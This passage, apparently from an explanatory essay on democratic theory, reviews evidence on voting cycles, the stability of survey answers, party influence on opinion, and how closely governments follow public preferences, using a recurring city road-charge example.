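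Cycles were rare even though few electorates had strictly single-peaked preferences. In about half of the elections, it took three dimensions to describe people's ratings. But most voters liked parties less the further those parties were from them on a left-right scale, and relatively few ranked the party in the middle last. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. One possible cycle would require both results to be reversed, but only 50 of the 938 respondents held the ranking that favours both reversals, with the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last.

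*BallotRank* (2026) likewise reports that 536 of 538 American elections with ranked ballots had a Condorcet winner, compared with about 74 per cent of 22,309 polls on a free website. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a clear Condorcet winner in only 37 per cent of its rankings of cities. Some of the other cases were ties, but people comparing cities also have no common scale like the left-right scale in politics.

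There are a few possible exceptions. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2016), in *Trump, Condorcet and Borda*, found signs that Republican voters' collective preferences in 2015 formed a cycle between Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker. Barbaro and Kurella also cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, which found no strict Condorcet winner in most of them but always found a party that met a weaker version of the test.

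This evidence makes it hard to believe that elections regularly hide cycles among parties or candidates. It is much weaker evidence against cycles among policies. The ways a council could divide money between wards do not fall on a left-right scale, and a survey of how much people like each party would not detect the cycle in the £12 million example.

The same surveys support Riker on voting rules. Under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61 per cent of elections. D66 was the Condorcet winner in the Netherlands in 2010 with 7 per cent of the vote. In Mexico in 2000, Vicente Fox won the presidency although, according to the survey, he would have lost a two-way race against each of his main rivals.

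### Whether discussion can give disagreement a structure

In *Deliberative democracy and social choice* (1992), Miller argued that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked. John Dryzek and Christian List developed the idea in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003). They set out conditions under which voting gives meaningful results despite Arrow's theorem, and argued that discussion can promote those conditions. They saw the theorem as a reason to include discussion in democracy, not a proof that democracy is impossible.

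People need not agree on an answer for this to work, as long as they come to see the question in a similar way. The resident who ranked the £5 fee last was thinking about whether the charge would clear the roads, while the others were thinking about its cost. If they talk, they may find that they disagree about a fact, and traffic engineers may persuade him that £5 would clear the roads. He would then rank £5 between £12 and nothing, and the cycle would disappear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and colleagues found in 2013 that deliberation sometimes has this effect.

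Jonathan Aldred (2004), commenting on the article, agreed that much of the conflict between the two theories is illusory but criticised details of the reconciliation. In reply, Dryzek and List (2004) accepted that their discussion of the independence condition had been partly ambiguous.

In practice, discussion can also add dimensions. Residents might agree that the question is how high the fee should be until somebody points out that the cameras record faces. Leaving the cameras out would simplify the vote but hide something people care about. Anyone who persuades the city that the charge is only a question of price also influences which resident is in the middle, and therefore which policy wins. Riker thought skilled politicians won by changing the terms of a dispute in this way, and constructivists such as Disch would agree.

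### Voting rulers out

Mackie, in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, argues that Riker's own alternative, liberalism, fails. One reason to agree is that if votes cannot show whom the people want, it is hard to see how they can show whom the people reject. A mayor in a cycle would beat one challenger and lose to another, so her defeat might reflect only which of them ran. And if voters removed officials at random, officials would have no reason to behave well. Elections would still let a country change its rulers without violence, which is valuable, but choosing rulers by lot could do the same.

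The Ostrogorski paradox is more damaging to the usual claims of election winners, because it can occur without a cycle or manipulation. In the example, Party X won fairly, yet none of its three positions has majority support. This gives Dahl's case against mandates an arithmetical basis. It does not show that there is no collective preference to represent, since three of the five voters want the tram and a good survey would reveal this.

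The objection raised by Schumpeter, Achen and Bartels depends on whether citizens hold political opinions of their own that last long enough for anyone to represent, so they can accept all the evidence on cycles. A person who supports a party because her parents did still has an orderly ranking, and it counts the same in Barbaro and Kurella's data as the ranking of someone who has read every manifesto.

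## How stable are citizens' political preferences?

If a researcher asks the nurse in March and again in September whether she supports the road charge, and her answers differ, she may have changed her mind, understood the question differently, or had no opinion and invented an answer to be polite. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about which of these explains most changed answers. The dispute matters most to people who think representatives should respond to what citizens want, because that view assumes citizens want something before a party or a pollster asks them.

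### Converse's panel

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a *panel*, a survey that interviews the same people more than once. Interviewers asked a sample of Americans the same policy questions three times between 1956 and 1960, on eight issues that included school desegregation, foreign aid, and whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. In 1964, Converse reported that on a typical question only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Respondents' party loyalties were much more stable than their views on any policy.

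Genuine changes of mind could not easily explain this. If seven people in twenty really switched sides every two years, about eleven in twenty would be on their original side after four years, including some who had switched back. But Converse found that people's first answers, given four years before their third, predicted the third just as well as their second answers did, given only two years before.

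Converse therefore proposed that the public contained one group whose views never changed and another that had no views and answered at random. Six people with fixed views and fourteen answering at random would produce his figure, because about seven of the fourteen would give the same answer twice by chance. This model fitted the answers about private business almost perfectly. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse thought that a small third group was genuinely changing its opinions on those. He concluded that much of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs even about issues that politicians had fought over for years.

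Converse thought each issue had an *issue public*, the people who cared enough to form a real opinion about it. None of the eight issue publics included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than a fifth, but they contained different people, so he did not think most people were indifferent to everything. The nurse, for example, could have a firm view of the road charge and none of the council's pension fund. Respondents who had raised a subject without prompting gave considerably more stable answers on it than the whole sample did, though their answers were still less stable than party loyalties.

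### Vague questions and fixed attitudes

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Christopher Achen (1975) argued that people with fixed attitudes may give changing answers to vague questions. If the nurse is asked whether the council should "do more about traffic", she might think of buses in March and cameras in September, and answer differently. Achen estimated this *measurement error* in Converse's data and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to the questions. He also found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions.

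In a simple version of this argument, each answer consists of a true attitude plus a random error. A question's *reliability* is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes. If the reliability is 0.4 and nobody's attitude changes, the answers in two waves of a panel will have a correlation of only 0.4 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), whether the waves are two years apart or four. Achen's explanation therefore predicts the same pattern that Converse had taken as a sign of random answers.

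Averaging the answers to several questions about the same attitude cancels out some of the error in each answer. If each question has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a scale of *k* questions as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Ten questions with reliability 0.4 each give a scale with reliability 4 / 4.6, or about 0.87.

| Questions in the scale | Correlation between waves if attitudes never change |
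|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 0.94 |

*The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) tested the idea by averaging answers to many survey questions. According to *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019), the test found stable opinions throughout the public, at least within broad areas of policy. The correlation between earlier and later answers differed by an average of only 0.15 between well-informed and poorly informed respondents. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* (Freeze and Montgomery, 2015) also argues that scholars have overstated how unstable and incoherent the public's preferences are.

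But a scale measures a general leaning, and the council has to decide on one charge. If a researcher averages the nurse's answers about buses, parking, clean air and the charge, he may learn that she reliably favours fewer cars in the centre, but she might still change her answer about the charge every time he asks.

Averaging also reduces random noise whatever its source, as Freeder and his co-authors point out. Even if the nurse answers inconsistently because she has not made up her mind, the average of her ten answers will be steadier than any one of them. We therefore cannot tell from a stable scale whether the noise came from the questions or from the nurse.

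### Answers from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both explanations. They thought that Converse's claim suited only very abstract issues, and that Achen's "error" was little more than a name for variation that nobody had explained. Their own theory begins with *considerations*, which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. It makes three assumptions:

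- Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- Chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, but those a person has thought about recently are more likely to.
- People answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.

Suppose the nurse has ten considerations about the road charge, six against it and four in favour, and just one comes to mind at random in each interview. She will give the same answer in two interviews only 52 per cent of the time, even though her considerations have not changed. A neighbour with nine considerations on one side and one on the other will give the same answer 82 per cent of the time. Under this theory, people can therefore hold preferences that are firmer than those of one of Converse's two groups but less firm than those of the other.

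Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher surveyed twice in 1987. In May, the teacher strongly favoured more government services and spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

In that survey, interviewers asked 457 people about jobs, government services and aid to black Americans, and spoke to 360 of them again a month later. They asked half the sample, just after they answered, what had gone through their minds. Depending on the issue, between 36 and 48 per cent of this group showed some sign of being torn. Interviewers asked the other half to talk about the main ideas in each question before answering it, and about three-quarters of them showed some sign of being torn.

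People's answers also tended to match the thoughts they reported. The correlation averaged about 0.7 when they described their thoughts after answering and about 0.4 when they did so before. Some of those who spoke afterwards may have been justifying the answer they had given. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to errors in recording the answers, and do not claim the correlations prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

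Their theory has a clearer advantage in explaining why the order of questions matters. In a Cold War experiment, 37 per cent of respondents would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73 per cent among those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Random errors would largely cancel out across a sample, so they could hardly double a percentage. The earlier question probably made people think about fair treatment when they answered the next one.

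Someone who accepts this theory might conclude that representatives have nothing definite to respond to. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* takes roughly this view, saying that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences". It accepts that people have meaningful values and beliefs, but finds them too incomplete and incoherent to base a theory of democracy on.

That conclusion goes too far. The nurse has good reason to be torn about a charge that gives her cleaner air but costs her £1,200 a year, and her conflicting considerations may all be real and long-standing. A councillor who knows only that she answered "no" has learned little about her. If he asks for her reasons, he may learn that a lower charge or a night bus would meet most of her objections.

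### Knowing where the parties stand

Freeder and his co-authors tested whether the noise came from the questions or from people's opinions. If vague questions were to blame, they reasoned, everyone's answers should be about equally unstable. Earlier researchers had therefore compared people with more and less general knowledge of politics, but the results were mixed. Freeder and his co-authors instead tested a narrower kind of knowledge, which Converse had called knowing "what goes with what". Respondents had it on an issue if they could correctly say, in both waves, which of two parties or candidates was further to the left.

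Respondents in an American panel from 1972 to 1976 gave far more stable answers to economic questions if they knew where the presidential candidates stood. The questions formed a four-item scale covering taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities.

| Issues on which the respondent placed the candidates correctly | Share of respondents | Correlation between 1972 and 1976 |
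|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.88 |

By comparison, the correlation rose only from 0.57 among the fifth of respondents with the least general knowledge to 0.67 among the fifth with the most. Differences in attentiveness between people could not explain the whole pattern either, because the same person's views tended to be more stable on issues where she knew the parties' positions. The researchers estimate that only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Even people who knew the parties' positions held stable views mainly when they agreed with their own party. However, views on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools were moderately stable even among people who did not know where the parties stood.

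Achen could reply that a question about health insurance is clearer to someone who knows how the parties have argued about it, so how vague a question is could depend on who answers it. This is a fair point, but it makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, and it does not help the council much. If a resident does not recognise the choice that councillors are debating, her answer to a question about it is a poor guide to what she wants, whether the problem is the question's wording or her own understanding.

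The study also leaves open whether people learn the parties' positions because they already care about an issue, or adopt the positions after learning them. Gabriel Lenz, who co-wrote the study, had examined the second process, which he calls *following*, in his 2012 book *Follow the Leader?* He used panels to test whether voters changed their choice of politician to fit their policy views or changed their views to fit the politician. He concluded that voters often pick a politician first and then adopt that politician's views.

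### When a party reverses its position

The best time to observe voters following their party is when it suddenly changes sides. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, used a five-wave panel survey around two such reversals in Denmark. The issues were unemployment benefit and early retirement pensions, and the Liberal Party was one that switched, according to Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow*. Supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially when their party switched, even if the new position contradicted their earlier views.

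Random answers cannot easily explain this, because they would not start moving toward the party's new position just after it switched. Slothuus and Petersen's earlier analysis of the Danish reversals, *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, found that opinions moved about as far as they do in experiments, and that supporters of different parties moved apart.

Still, a party that reverses its position also gives reasons, and some supporters may have found them convincing. Supporters of other parties heard the same debate, so the reasons alone may not explain why the two groups moved apart. But people may listen more carefully to arguments from a party they trust. The Danish evidence shows that parties can move opinion quickly, but it shows less clearly how much their supporters thought about the arguments.

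Parties' influence also has a limit. Slothuus and Bisgaard's *Party over Pocketbook*, another study of Danish voters, examined an issue with large personal consequences for some citizens. Learning a party's position moved opinion at least as much as in previous research, but it did not lead people to go against their self-interest. This is compatible with the other finding, because a person's earlier view of a policy may not match her interest. The nurse's party might easily change her mind about whether the charge would reduce traffic, but fail to persuade her to pay £1,200 that she needs for rent. Slothuus's *When Can Political Parties Lead Public Opinion?* likewise found that supporters' preferences shifted when a major party suddenly changed how it presented an issue, but that even strong partisans did not follow uncritically.

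More recently, researchers have asked whether parties can lead their voters in any ideological direction. Jensen's *Are political parties able to influence public opinion* tests this in an experiment with Danish Social Democrats, and argues that people adopt their party's policies because they identify with the party as a social group. In a 2025 article that builds on the Danish study, Nemčok and others point out that if voters adopt even positions that clash with their party's ideology, they no longer have a reason to punish the party for changing its position. This could explain why researchers have struggled to find that parties lose votes after cutting welfare.

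It is also a problem for anyone who relies on elections to hold governments to account. Suppose the nurse votes for a party because it opposes the road charge, and the party then introduces one. She can punish it for breaking its promise, but only if she still opposes the charge. If the party has already persuaded her to accept it, the next election result will not reflect the broken promise.

### Competing frames and conversation

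Politicians can also influence opinion by changing what an issue seems to be about. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson say a *framing effect* occurs when a speaker emphasises some of the relevant considerations and people then rely on those to form their opinions. For example, if a speaker describes a hate group's rally as a matter of free speech, the audience will judge the rally by their views on free speech. Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict this, because the speaker has made one consideration easier to recall.

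But in many experiments, people hear only one side and then answer alone. Druckman (2004) found in *Political Preference Formation* that framing effects weaken when people hear competing frames or discuss the issue. In his work with Nelson on opinions about campaign finance reform, conversation eliminated the effect when people had read different frames, but not when they had all read the same one. Ten drivers who have read the same leaflet about the cost of the charge will probably keep their opinions after discussing it. If half of them have read about asthma instead, neither leaflet is likely to determine what the group thinks.

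Druckman's results do not show that people return to an opinion they held before anyone tried to influence them, because they may have formed a new one with more considerations in mind. Competition also does not always protect voters from their own party's influence. When Denmark's Liberals changed sides, their supporters followed, even though the country had opposition parties and a free press. Two leaflets from strangers may cancel each other out, but a voter who trusts only one of two parties has little reason to weigh their arguments equally.

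### What each account can take from this

Those who want representatives to respond to citizens can rely on issue publics, on attitudes towards broad areas of policy, and on subjects such as abortion where many people have stable views. A poll on a single policy is a less reliable guide. Suppose 40 per cent of residents have firm views on the road charge, and three-quarters of these support it. If everyone else answers at random, the poll will show 60 per cent in favour, which correctly shows majority support among people with firm views but understates its size. If the wording instead leads two-thirds of the others to say "no", the poll will show an even split, although nobody with a firm view has changed their mind. A council that wants to follow opinion should therefore ask the question in several ways and find out how many residents have thought about it.

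Urbinati expects citizens to revise their judgments as they argue, so her account does not require their opinions to stay the same. Druckman's results give her some evidence that argument makes people harder to steer. The Danish reversals fit her account less well, because people who adopt a new view as soon as their party announces it may not have judged it at all.

Constructivists, including Disch, can cite the same reversals as evidence that politicians help to form preferences. But party supporters seem to keep some of their own interests even as politicians influence them, so constructivists cannot assume that a party can shape its supporters' preferences however it likes.

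Sceptics in the tradition of Schumpeter find their strongest support in Converse's work and in the estimate that only a minority of people have stable views on many issues. Their case is strong for policies that most residents have never thought about, but much weaker for people like the nurse, who drives to work five days a week and has good reason to pay attention to a charge on driving.

### Separating changed minds from noisy answers

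To tell how many people have really changed their minds, researchers need to know how much people's answers vary when nothing has happened. Suppose they ask 1,000 supporters of the mayor's party several questions about the road charge, and ask them again two weeks later. By then 200 people have changed sides, 100 in each direction. The party then drops its opposition to the charge. In the next interviews, 300 people move towards the charge and 60 move away. Random variation in answers would not produce this net movement of 240 people.

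Some of the 240 might only be repeating a line they had just heard on the news. The researchers should return after six months, when news coverage has faded, and remind a randomly chosen half of the sample of the party's position before asking about the charge. If support has lasted only among those who got the reminder, most of the earlier shift reflected what was on people's minds at the time. If it has lasted equally in both halves, many of the 240 probably did change their minds. Asking for reasons would help show whether they had thought about the policy or simply trusted the party.

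The study should also include supporters of other parties, to account for events that affect everyone, and it should cover more than one policy. In *Putting partisan influence into political context*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two reforms that Finland's government passed at the same time. The first, which was initially popular, raised the age of compulsory education. The second, which was unpopular, ended a route to early retirement for older workers who had lost their jobs. Researchers can use such a pair to test whether a party has as much influence when it asks its supporters to accept something they dislike.

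The hardest part of studying whether parties change citizens' opinions is measuring those opinions before a party changes its position. Slothuus and Bisgaard note in a summary for the *American Journal of Political Science* that researchers usually start too late to identify any effect. A referendum is easier to plan for because its date is known in advance. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) used a panel that interviewed Danes before and during a referendum campaign to test whether learning their party's position led people to form an opinion that agreed with it.

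## How closely do elected governments follow public opinion?

Political scientists have measured the gap between public opinion and policy many times, but they know less about what causes it. For example, a council may not introduce a road charge even when a careful survey shows that most residents firmly support it. Councillors may not know what residents think, or they may know and prefer to please a haulage company that opposes the charge. Better information would help only if they don't know. Sabl and other theorists also doubt that responsiveness is the right standard for a democracy.

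### Responding without matching

Matsusaka (2025) gives formulas for the two usual measures, congruence and responsiveness. Congruence depends on the distance between what a legislator does and what her constituents want. Responsiveness is how much legislators' actions differ, on average, for each one-unit difference in what their constituents want.

The two measures can give completely different results. Suppose two countries each have four cities that set a daily road charge. The second column shows the charge that the median resident of each city wants.

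| City | Fee residents want | Fee in country A | Fee in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £6 | £5 |
| 2 | £4 | £8 | £5 |
| 3 | £6 | £10 | £5 |
| 4 | £8 | £12 | £5 |

In country A, councils charge £2 more wherever residents want a fee £2 higher. The slope relating actual fees to preferred fees is 1, but every council charges £4 more than its residents want. Councils in country B all charge £5 regardless of what residents want, so the slope is zero, but their fees differ from residents' preferences by an average of only £2. Country A would therefore seem more democratic if a researcher measured only responsiveness, but less democratic if they measured only the distance between fees and preferences.

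### Policies in the American states

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) is the best-known study of how closely policy in US states follows public opinion. Lax and Phillips used national surveys to estimate each state's support for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. States were much more likely to have a policy if their residents supported it, even after Lax and Phillips allowed for other influences. But policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

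The states responded to public opinion even though their policies matched the majority only half the time, as often as a coin toss would. Suppose support for a road charge in six cities is 35, 45, 55, 60, 65 and 75 per cent, and each council acts only when support passes 70 per cent. Only the last city gets a charge, so three of the six councils have done what their majority wants. That is no better than chance, although all six based their decision on opinion. A system with many points at which opponents can block a change might behave like this. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up with newer data, confirms the deficit but finds some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration issues. It also finds that states are more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority is large, as the example would predict.

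Matsusaka notes that several other studies also found that particular policies match public opinion about half the time. Individual legislators match it somewhat more often. In some states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on whether to keep a new law. Matsusaka (2024) compared legislators' votes on laws put to such a vote with their constituents' votes, instead of relying on survey estimates. Across 32 laws in nine states and 4,094 legislative votes, legislators sided with their district's majority 66 per cent of the time.

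These laws are not typical, because each had opponents determined enough to gather signatures against it. The public also voted after the legislature did, and the campaign in between may have changed opinions. Even so, 66 per cent suggests that legislators follow their districts more often than they would by chance, but much less often than a delegate should.

### The public as a thermostat

How much people want a government to do is one thing, and how much *more* they want it to do is another, because the second depends on what the government does already. Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy*, compare the public to a thermostat and policymakers to a furnace. When policy is colder than people like, they signal for more. Policymakers turn up the heat, and the signal weakens as the temperature approaches what people wanted. In its simplest form, the model is a subtraction:

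demand for more = preferred level of policy − current level of policy

Suppose the typical resident wants the city to spend £10 million a year on buses.

| Year | Preferred spending (£m) | Actual spending (£m) | Demand for more (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| 4 | 15 | 11 | 4 |

Suppose a voter consistently wants her city to spend £10 million. In the first year the city spends less than that, and she tells a pollster it should spend more. By the third year it spends over £10 million, and she says it should spend less. Her answer changed because spending did, not because she answered at random or a party persuaded her. This is an ordinary reason for survey answers to change.

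It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and miss a real change in preferences. In the fourth year, the hospital moves to the edge of the city and she comes to want £15 million. Her demand for more is the same as in the first year, so anyone comparing those two surveys would conclude that she had not changed her mind. Soroka (2017) suggests that something similar happened in the United States. Americans' demand for more welfare spending, measured as the share who want more minus the share who want less, looks roughly flat over about forty years. But Soroka and Wlezien's estimate of the level of spending Americans prefer has risen, largely because of changes in the economy. That estimate depends on their statistical model, since the survey never asked people to name a level.

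To test the thermostatic model, Soroka and Wlezien compared government budgets with opinion polls in a total of nineteen policy areas in the United States, Britain and Canada, the only countries with long enough records of both. As spending rose, the public's demand for more fell, and governments changed their spending when demand changed. Both reactions varied, partly with how prominent an issue was and how the constitution divided power.

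People can only react to a change in policy if they hear about it. According to the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left?*, an interview with Soroka and Wlezien, television and newspaper coverage indicates fairly well which way national policy is heading. The public as a whole, including people who follow politics less closely, notices this and adjusts.

This evidence limits what constructivists can claim. Soroka and Wlezien found that when governments spend more, public demand for further increases falls. If governments mostly taught people to want whatever they were doing, a government that spent more on buses would instead find residents asking for even more. The public seems to judge spending against some standard that does not simply move with policy, although politicians and newspapers may have helped to set that standard.

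The thermostatic model cannot show that citizens get what they want. A council could add £1 million to the bus budget every time residents wanted £1 million more, yet always spend £5 million less than they wanted. The model also suits questions of degree better than yes-or-no questions. Residents who object to cameras that record faces, for example, would not be satisfied if the city installed half as many.

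### Whose opinions count

A government's policies could match majority opinion perfectly by coincidence, if it was responding to richer citizens who happened to agree with the majority. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to separate the influence of these groups, using American survey questions about proposed policies that Gilens had collected for 1981 to 2002. He had estimated support for each policy among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and recorded whether the government adopted it. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of the affluent and of organised interests, those of middle-income Americans made almost no difference to whether a policy was adopted. They concluded that a majority that disagrees with economic elites or organised interests generally loses.

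The "rich" in these data are people who earn more than nine out of ten Americans, so they include many doctors but few billionaires. *When do the Rich Win?*, a reply by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien that used the same 1,779 policies, reports that majorities of the rich and of middle-income Americans took the same side on 89.6 per cent of them. The correlation between the two groups' levels of support was 0.94. When two groups' preferences are this similar, it is difficult to determine statistically which group policymakers are following.

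Branham and his co-authors therefore looked only at the 185 policies on which the majorities disagreed.

| | Policies | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, rich opposed | 78 | 20 (26%) | 58 |
| Rich in favour, middle opposed | 107 | 40 (37%) | 67 |

The rich got their way 98 times (53 per cent): 40 policies they supported were adopted, and 58 they opposed failed. The middle got its way 87 times. The gap of eleven over 22 years could be due to chance. The rich did not always push policy to the right. For example, they supported access to the abortion pill RU-486, which the middle opposed, and the policy changed.

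But counting wins understates the influence of the rich. Most proposals in American politics fail, and the middle opposed these policies more often than the rich did. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted each of the 185 policies with the same 32 per cent probability, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of the actual result. It is therefore better to compare adoption rates, which were 37 per cent for policies favoured only by the rich and 26 per cent for those favoured only by the middle. Branham and colleagues report that this difference just reaches statistical significance. They also found that when both groups were on the same side, a policy was about ten percentage points more likely to pass if the rich supported it more strongly than the middle did. The rich had an advantage, but a much smaller one than the conclusion of Gilens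 and Page suggests.

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose 70 per cent of middle-income residents and 60 per cent of rich residents want a tram, while 40 and 30 per cent, respectively, want a road charge. The groups' support differs by ten points on each proposal, but both prefer the tram. A council would therefore build the tram whether it listened only to the rich or only to middle-income residents. Enns shows that even where the two groups' levels of support diverge, American policy is about what it would be if policymakers had represented middle-income people and ignored the rich.

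He calls this coincidental representation. It is a weak kind, because the nurse gets her tram only as long as richer residents want one too. By the republican standard of joint control, she has been lucky rather than powerful. Branham and his co-authors found that poor Americans did somewhat worse than the other groups, mostly because middle-income and rich Americans blocked policies that the poor favoured.

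Studies comparing taxes and benefits across rich democracies find a larger role for the middle class. Fiscal policy in these countries has largely served middle-class economic interests, even as market incomes grew more unequal. The rich have had little influence over redistribution except when parties that represent them are in government. However, much of this evidence is about who benefits from policy, and people can benefit from a policy they oppose, as the nurse might from the road charge. The evidence therefore does not contradict the American findings about whose opinions predict policy, but it suggests that wealth brings less influence in some areas of policy than in others.

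### What politicians think the public wants

Citizens often suspect that politicians neither know nor care what the public wants. *Politicians' Reading of Public Opinion and its Biases*, by Walgrave, Soontjens and Sevenans, cites a Belgian survey from April 2020 in which 54 per cent said that politicians and parties were not aware of what citizens wanted. Only 17 per cent agreed that most politicians cared about ordinary people.

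In Mansbridge's selection model, a councillor can match her voters' views by following her own. But where her views differ from theirs, she will fail to represent them, and she cannot correct this unless she knows about the difference. Even a trustee who intends to go against public opinion needs to know what it is so that she can explain her decision.

*Inaccurate Politicians*, by Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, is the largest test of how well politicians know public opinion. The researchers interviewed 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. They chose prominent policies, usually eight in each country, and asked the politicians what percentage of people with an opinion agreed with each one. They compared the answers with surveys of at least 1,000 citizens per country. They also asked citizens to guess what everyone else thought.

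| Estimates of general public opinion | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, out of eight, with the majority placed on the wrong side | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Average error in percentage points | 17.6 | 20.9 |

Politicians did better than random guessing, which would have put the majority on the wrong side four times out of eight and missed by about 30 points. But they did only slightly better than people with no professional reason to know public opinion, and about a fifth of them did no better than chance at identifying which side the majority took. Seventy per cent of the mistakes concerned policies on which at least 60 per cent of citizens took the same side, so close divisions of opinion do not explain most of them. Politicians were no better at estimating the views of their own party's voters.

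The ministers, party leaders and parliamentary leaders in these interviews were hardly more accurate than backbenchers. Like ordinary citizens, politicians tended to assume that other people shared their opinions.

Politicians mostly erred by overestimating how conservative the public was. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron reported in 2018 that American politicians made this error about their constituents. They suggested that this was because conservatives contacted politicians more often, and in their survey data Republican voters were more likely than Democratic ones to say they had contacted a representative. In the four-country interviews, 81 per cent of politicians overestimated how conservative citizens were, ranging from 64 per cent in French-speaking Belgium to 92 per cent in Canada. On immigration, however, Canadian and German politicians thought the public more liberal than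 it was. But outside the United States, conservatives did not consistently contact politicians more than other people did, so the cause of the overestimate there remains unclear.

Mistakes of this size could account for much of the gap between opinion and policy. A politician who always followed what she believed the majority wanted, and was wrong 29 per cent of the time, would vote with the real majority 71 per cent of the time. Matsusaka found that American legislators did so 66 per cent of the time. But the two numbers come from different countries and concern different publics, and there is no evidence that legislators misjudged opinion on the same issues where they voted against the majority.

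A mistaken belief can also result from unequal power. If a councillor's diary is full of meetings with the haulage company, she may believe that nobody wants the road charge. She lacks information because the company can afford to send someone to her office, while a nurse who supports the charge is on shift. An accurate poll would correct her mistake, but it wouldn't change whom she meets the following week.

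### Telling legislators what voters want

Two sets of field experiments have tried to correct politicians' beliefs, with apparently opposite results.

In a study published in 2011, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a proposed tax rebate before state legislators voted on it. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted. Because the recipients were chosen at random, other differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain this. Some legislators had evidently been willing to follow their constituents' opinion but had not known what it was.

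In two experiments reported in 2021, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions on a range of issues. Despite repeated reminders, only 11 per cent looked at it. Those who did were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought.

These results can be reconciled. In New Mexico, legislators received one figure about one bill just before they voted on it. The dashboard offered figures on many subjects, but legislators had to look them up, perhaps at a time when they had no related decision to make. A councillor might read a letter about next week's vote on the road charge but never open a website about her ward's opinions. The experiments also differed in that Butler and Nickerson measured votes, while Kalla and Porter measured beliefs. A legislator can use a figure when voting and forget it by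 the time a researcher asks.

Another possible explanation is that the letter gave legislators a new incentive as well as new information. A legislator who receives a poll of her district from outside researchers knows that other people have it too. If she votes against it, an opponent may point this out at the next election. She may already have known what her constituents wanted, and changed her vote only because she could no longer claim not to know. If so, the New Mexico experiment shows that polls can change votes, but it doesn't show that legislators had been voting against their constituents' wishes out of ignorance.

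The dashboard is stronger evidence against the idea that politicians want to know public opinion and only lack the means. Nearly nine in ten legislators did not look at it, although the information was free and concerned their own voters. Some may have distrusted the figures or been too busy, since legislators receive a lot of unsolicited advice. But if they had needed to follow opinion to keep their seats, more of them would probably have made time to look.

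### When representatives have no reason to listen

*What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, a *Boston Review* essay by Daniel Berliner, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, discusses using technology to collect citizens' views. Berliner accepts that representatives often misperceive what people need and want, but he thinks they are unresponsive mainly because of how power is distributed. Where policymakers have no incentive to do what citizens ask, he argues, helping more citizens to be heard will change little.

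Berliner adds that it can do harm, because a council that collects 20,000 comments on the road charge and has software summarise them can claim to have consulted the city even if it had already made up its mind. People who might have organised against the decision may fill in the form instead. He recalls that the health policy expert Sherry Arnstein called such exercises "window dressing".

The sugar subsidy that Manin and his colleagues describe supports his argument about power, since senators already know without polling that consumers dislike paying more for sugar. The evidence on income fits it less well. If power explained nearly everything, the rich should have got their way over middle-income people far more often than they did when the two groups disagreed, unless the power that matters belongs to organised industries or to people much richer than those at the 90th percentile, which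 the income data cannot rule out.

Berliner still sees value in information from citizens, who can point out problems that officials have missed, offer new ways of seeing an issue, or suggest solutions. A city government that wants to fix its potholes benefits from knowing where they are. In Berliner's view, how much AI can help depends on what policymakers want to learn. Software can sort many complaints quickly, but other purposes require somebody who knows the local circumstances to pay attention to what people mean. If a hospital nurse writes that the new night bus "is no use to us", a program may count this as opposition to the bus, while a councillor who knows the hospital's shifts might realise that it leaves ten minutes too early.

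### Separating ignorance from indifference

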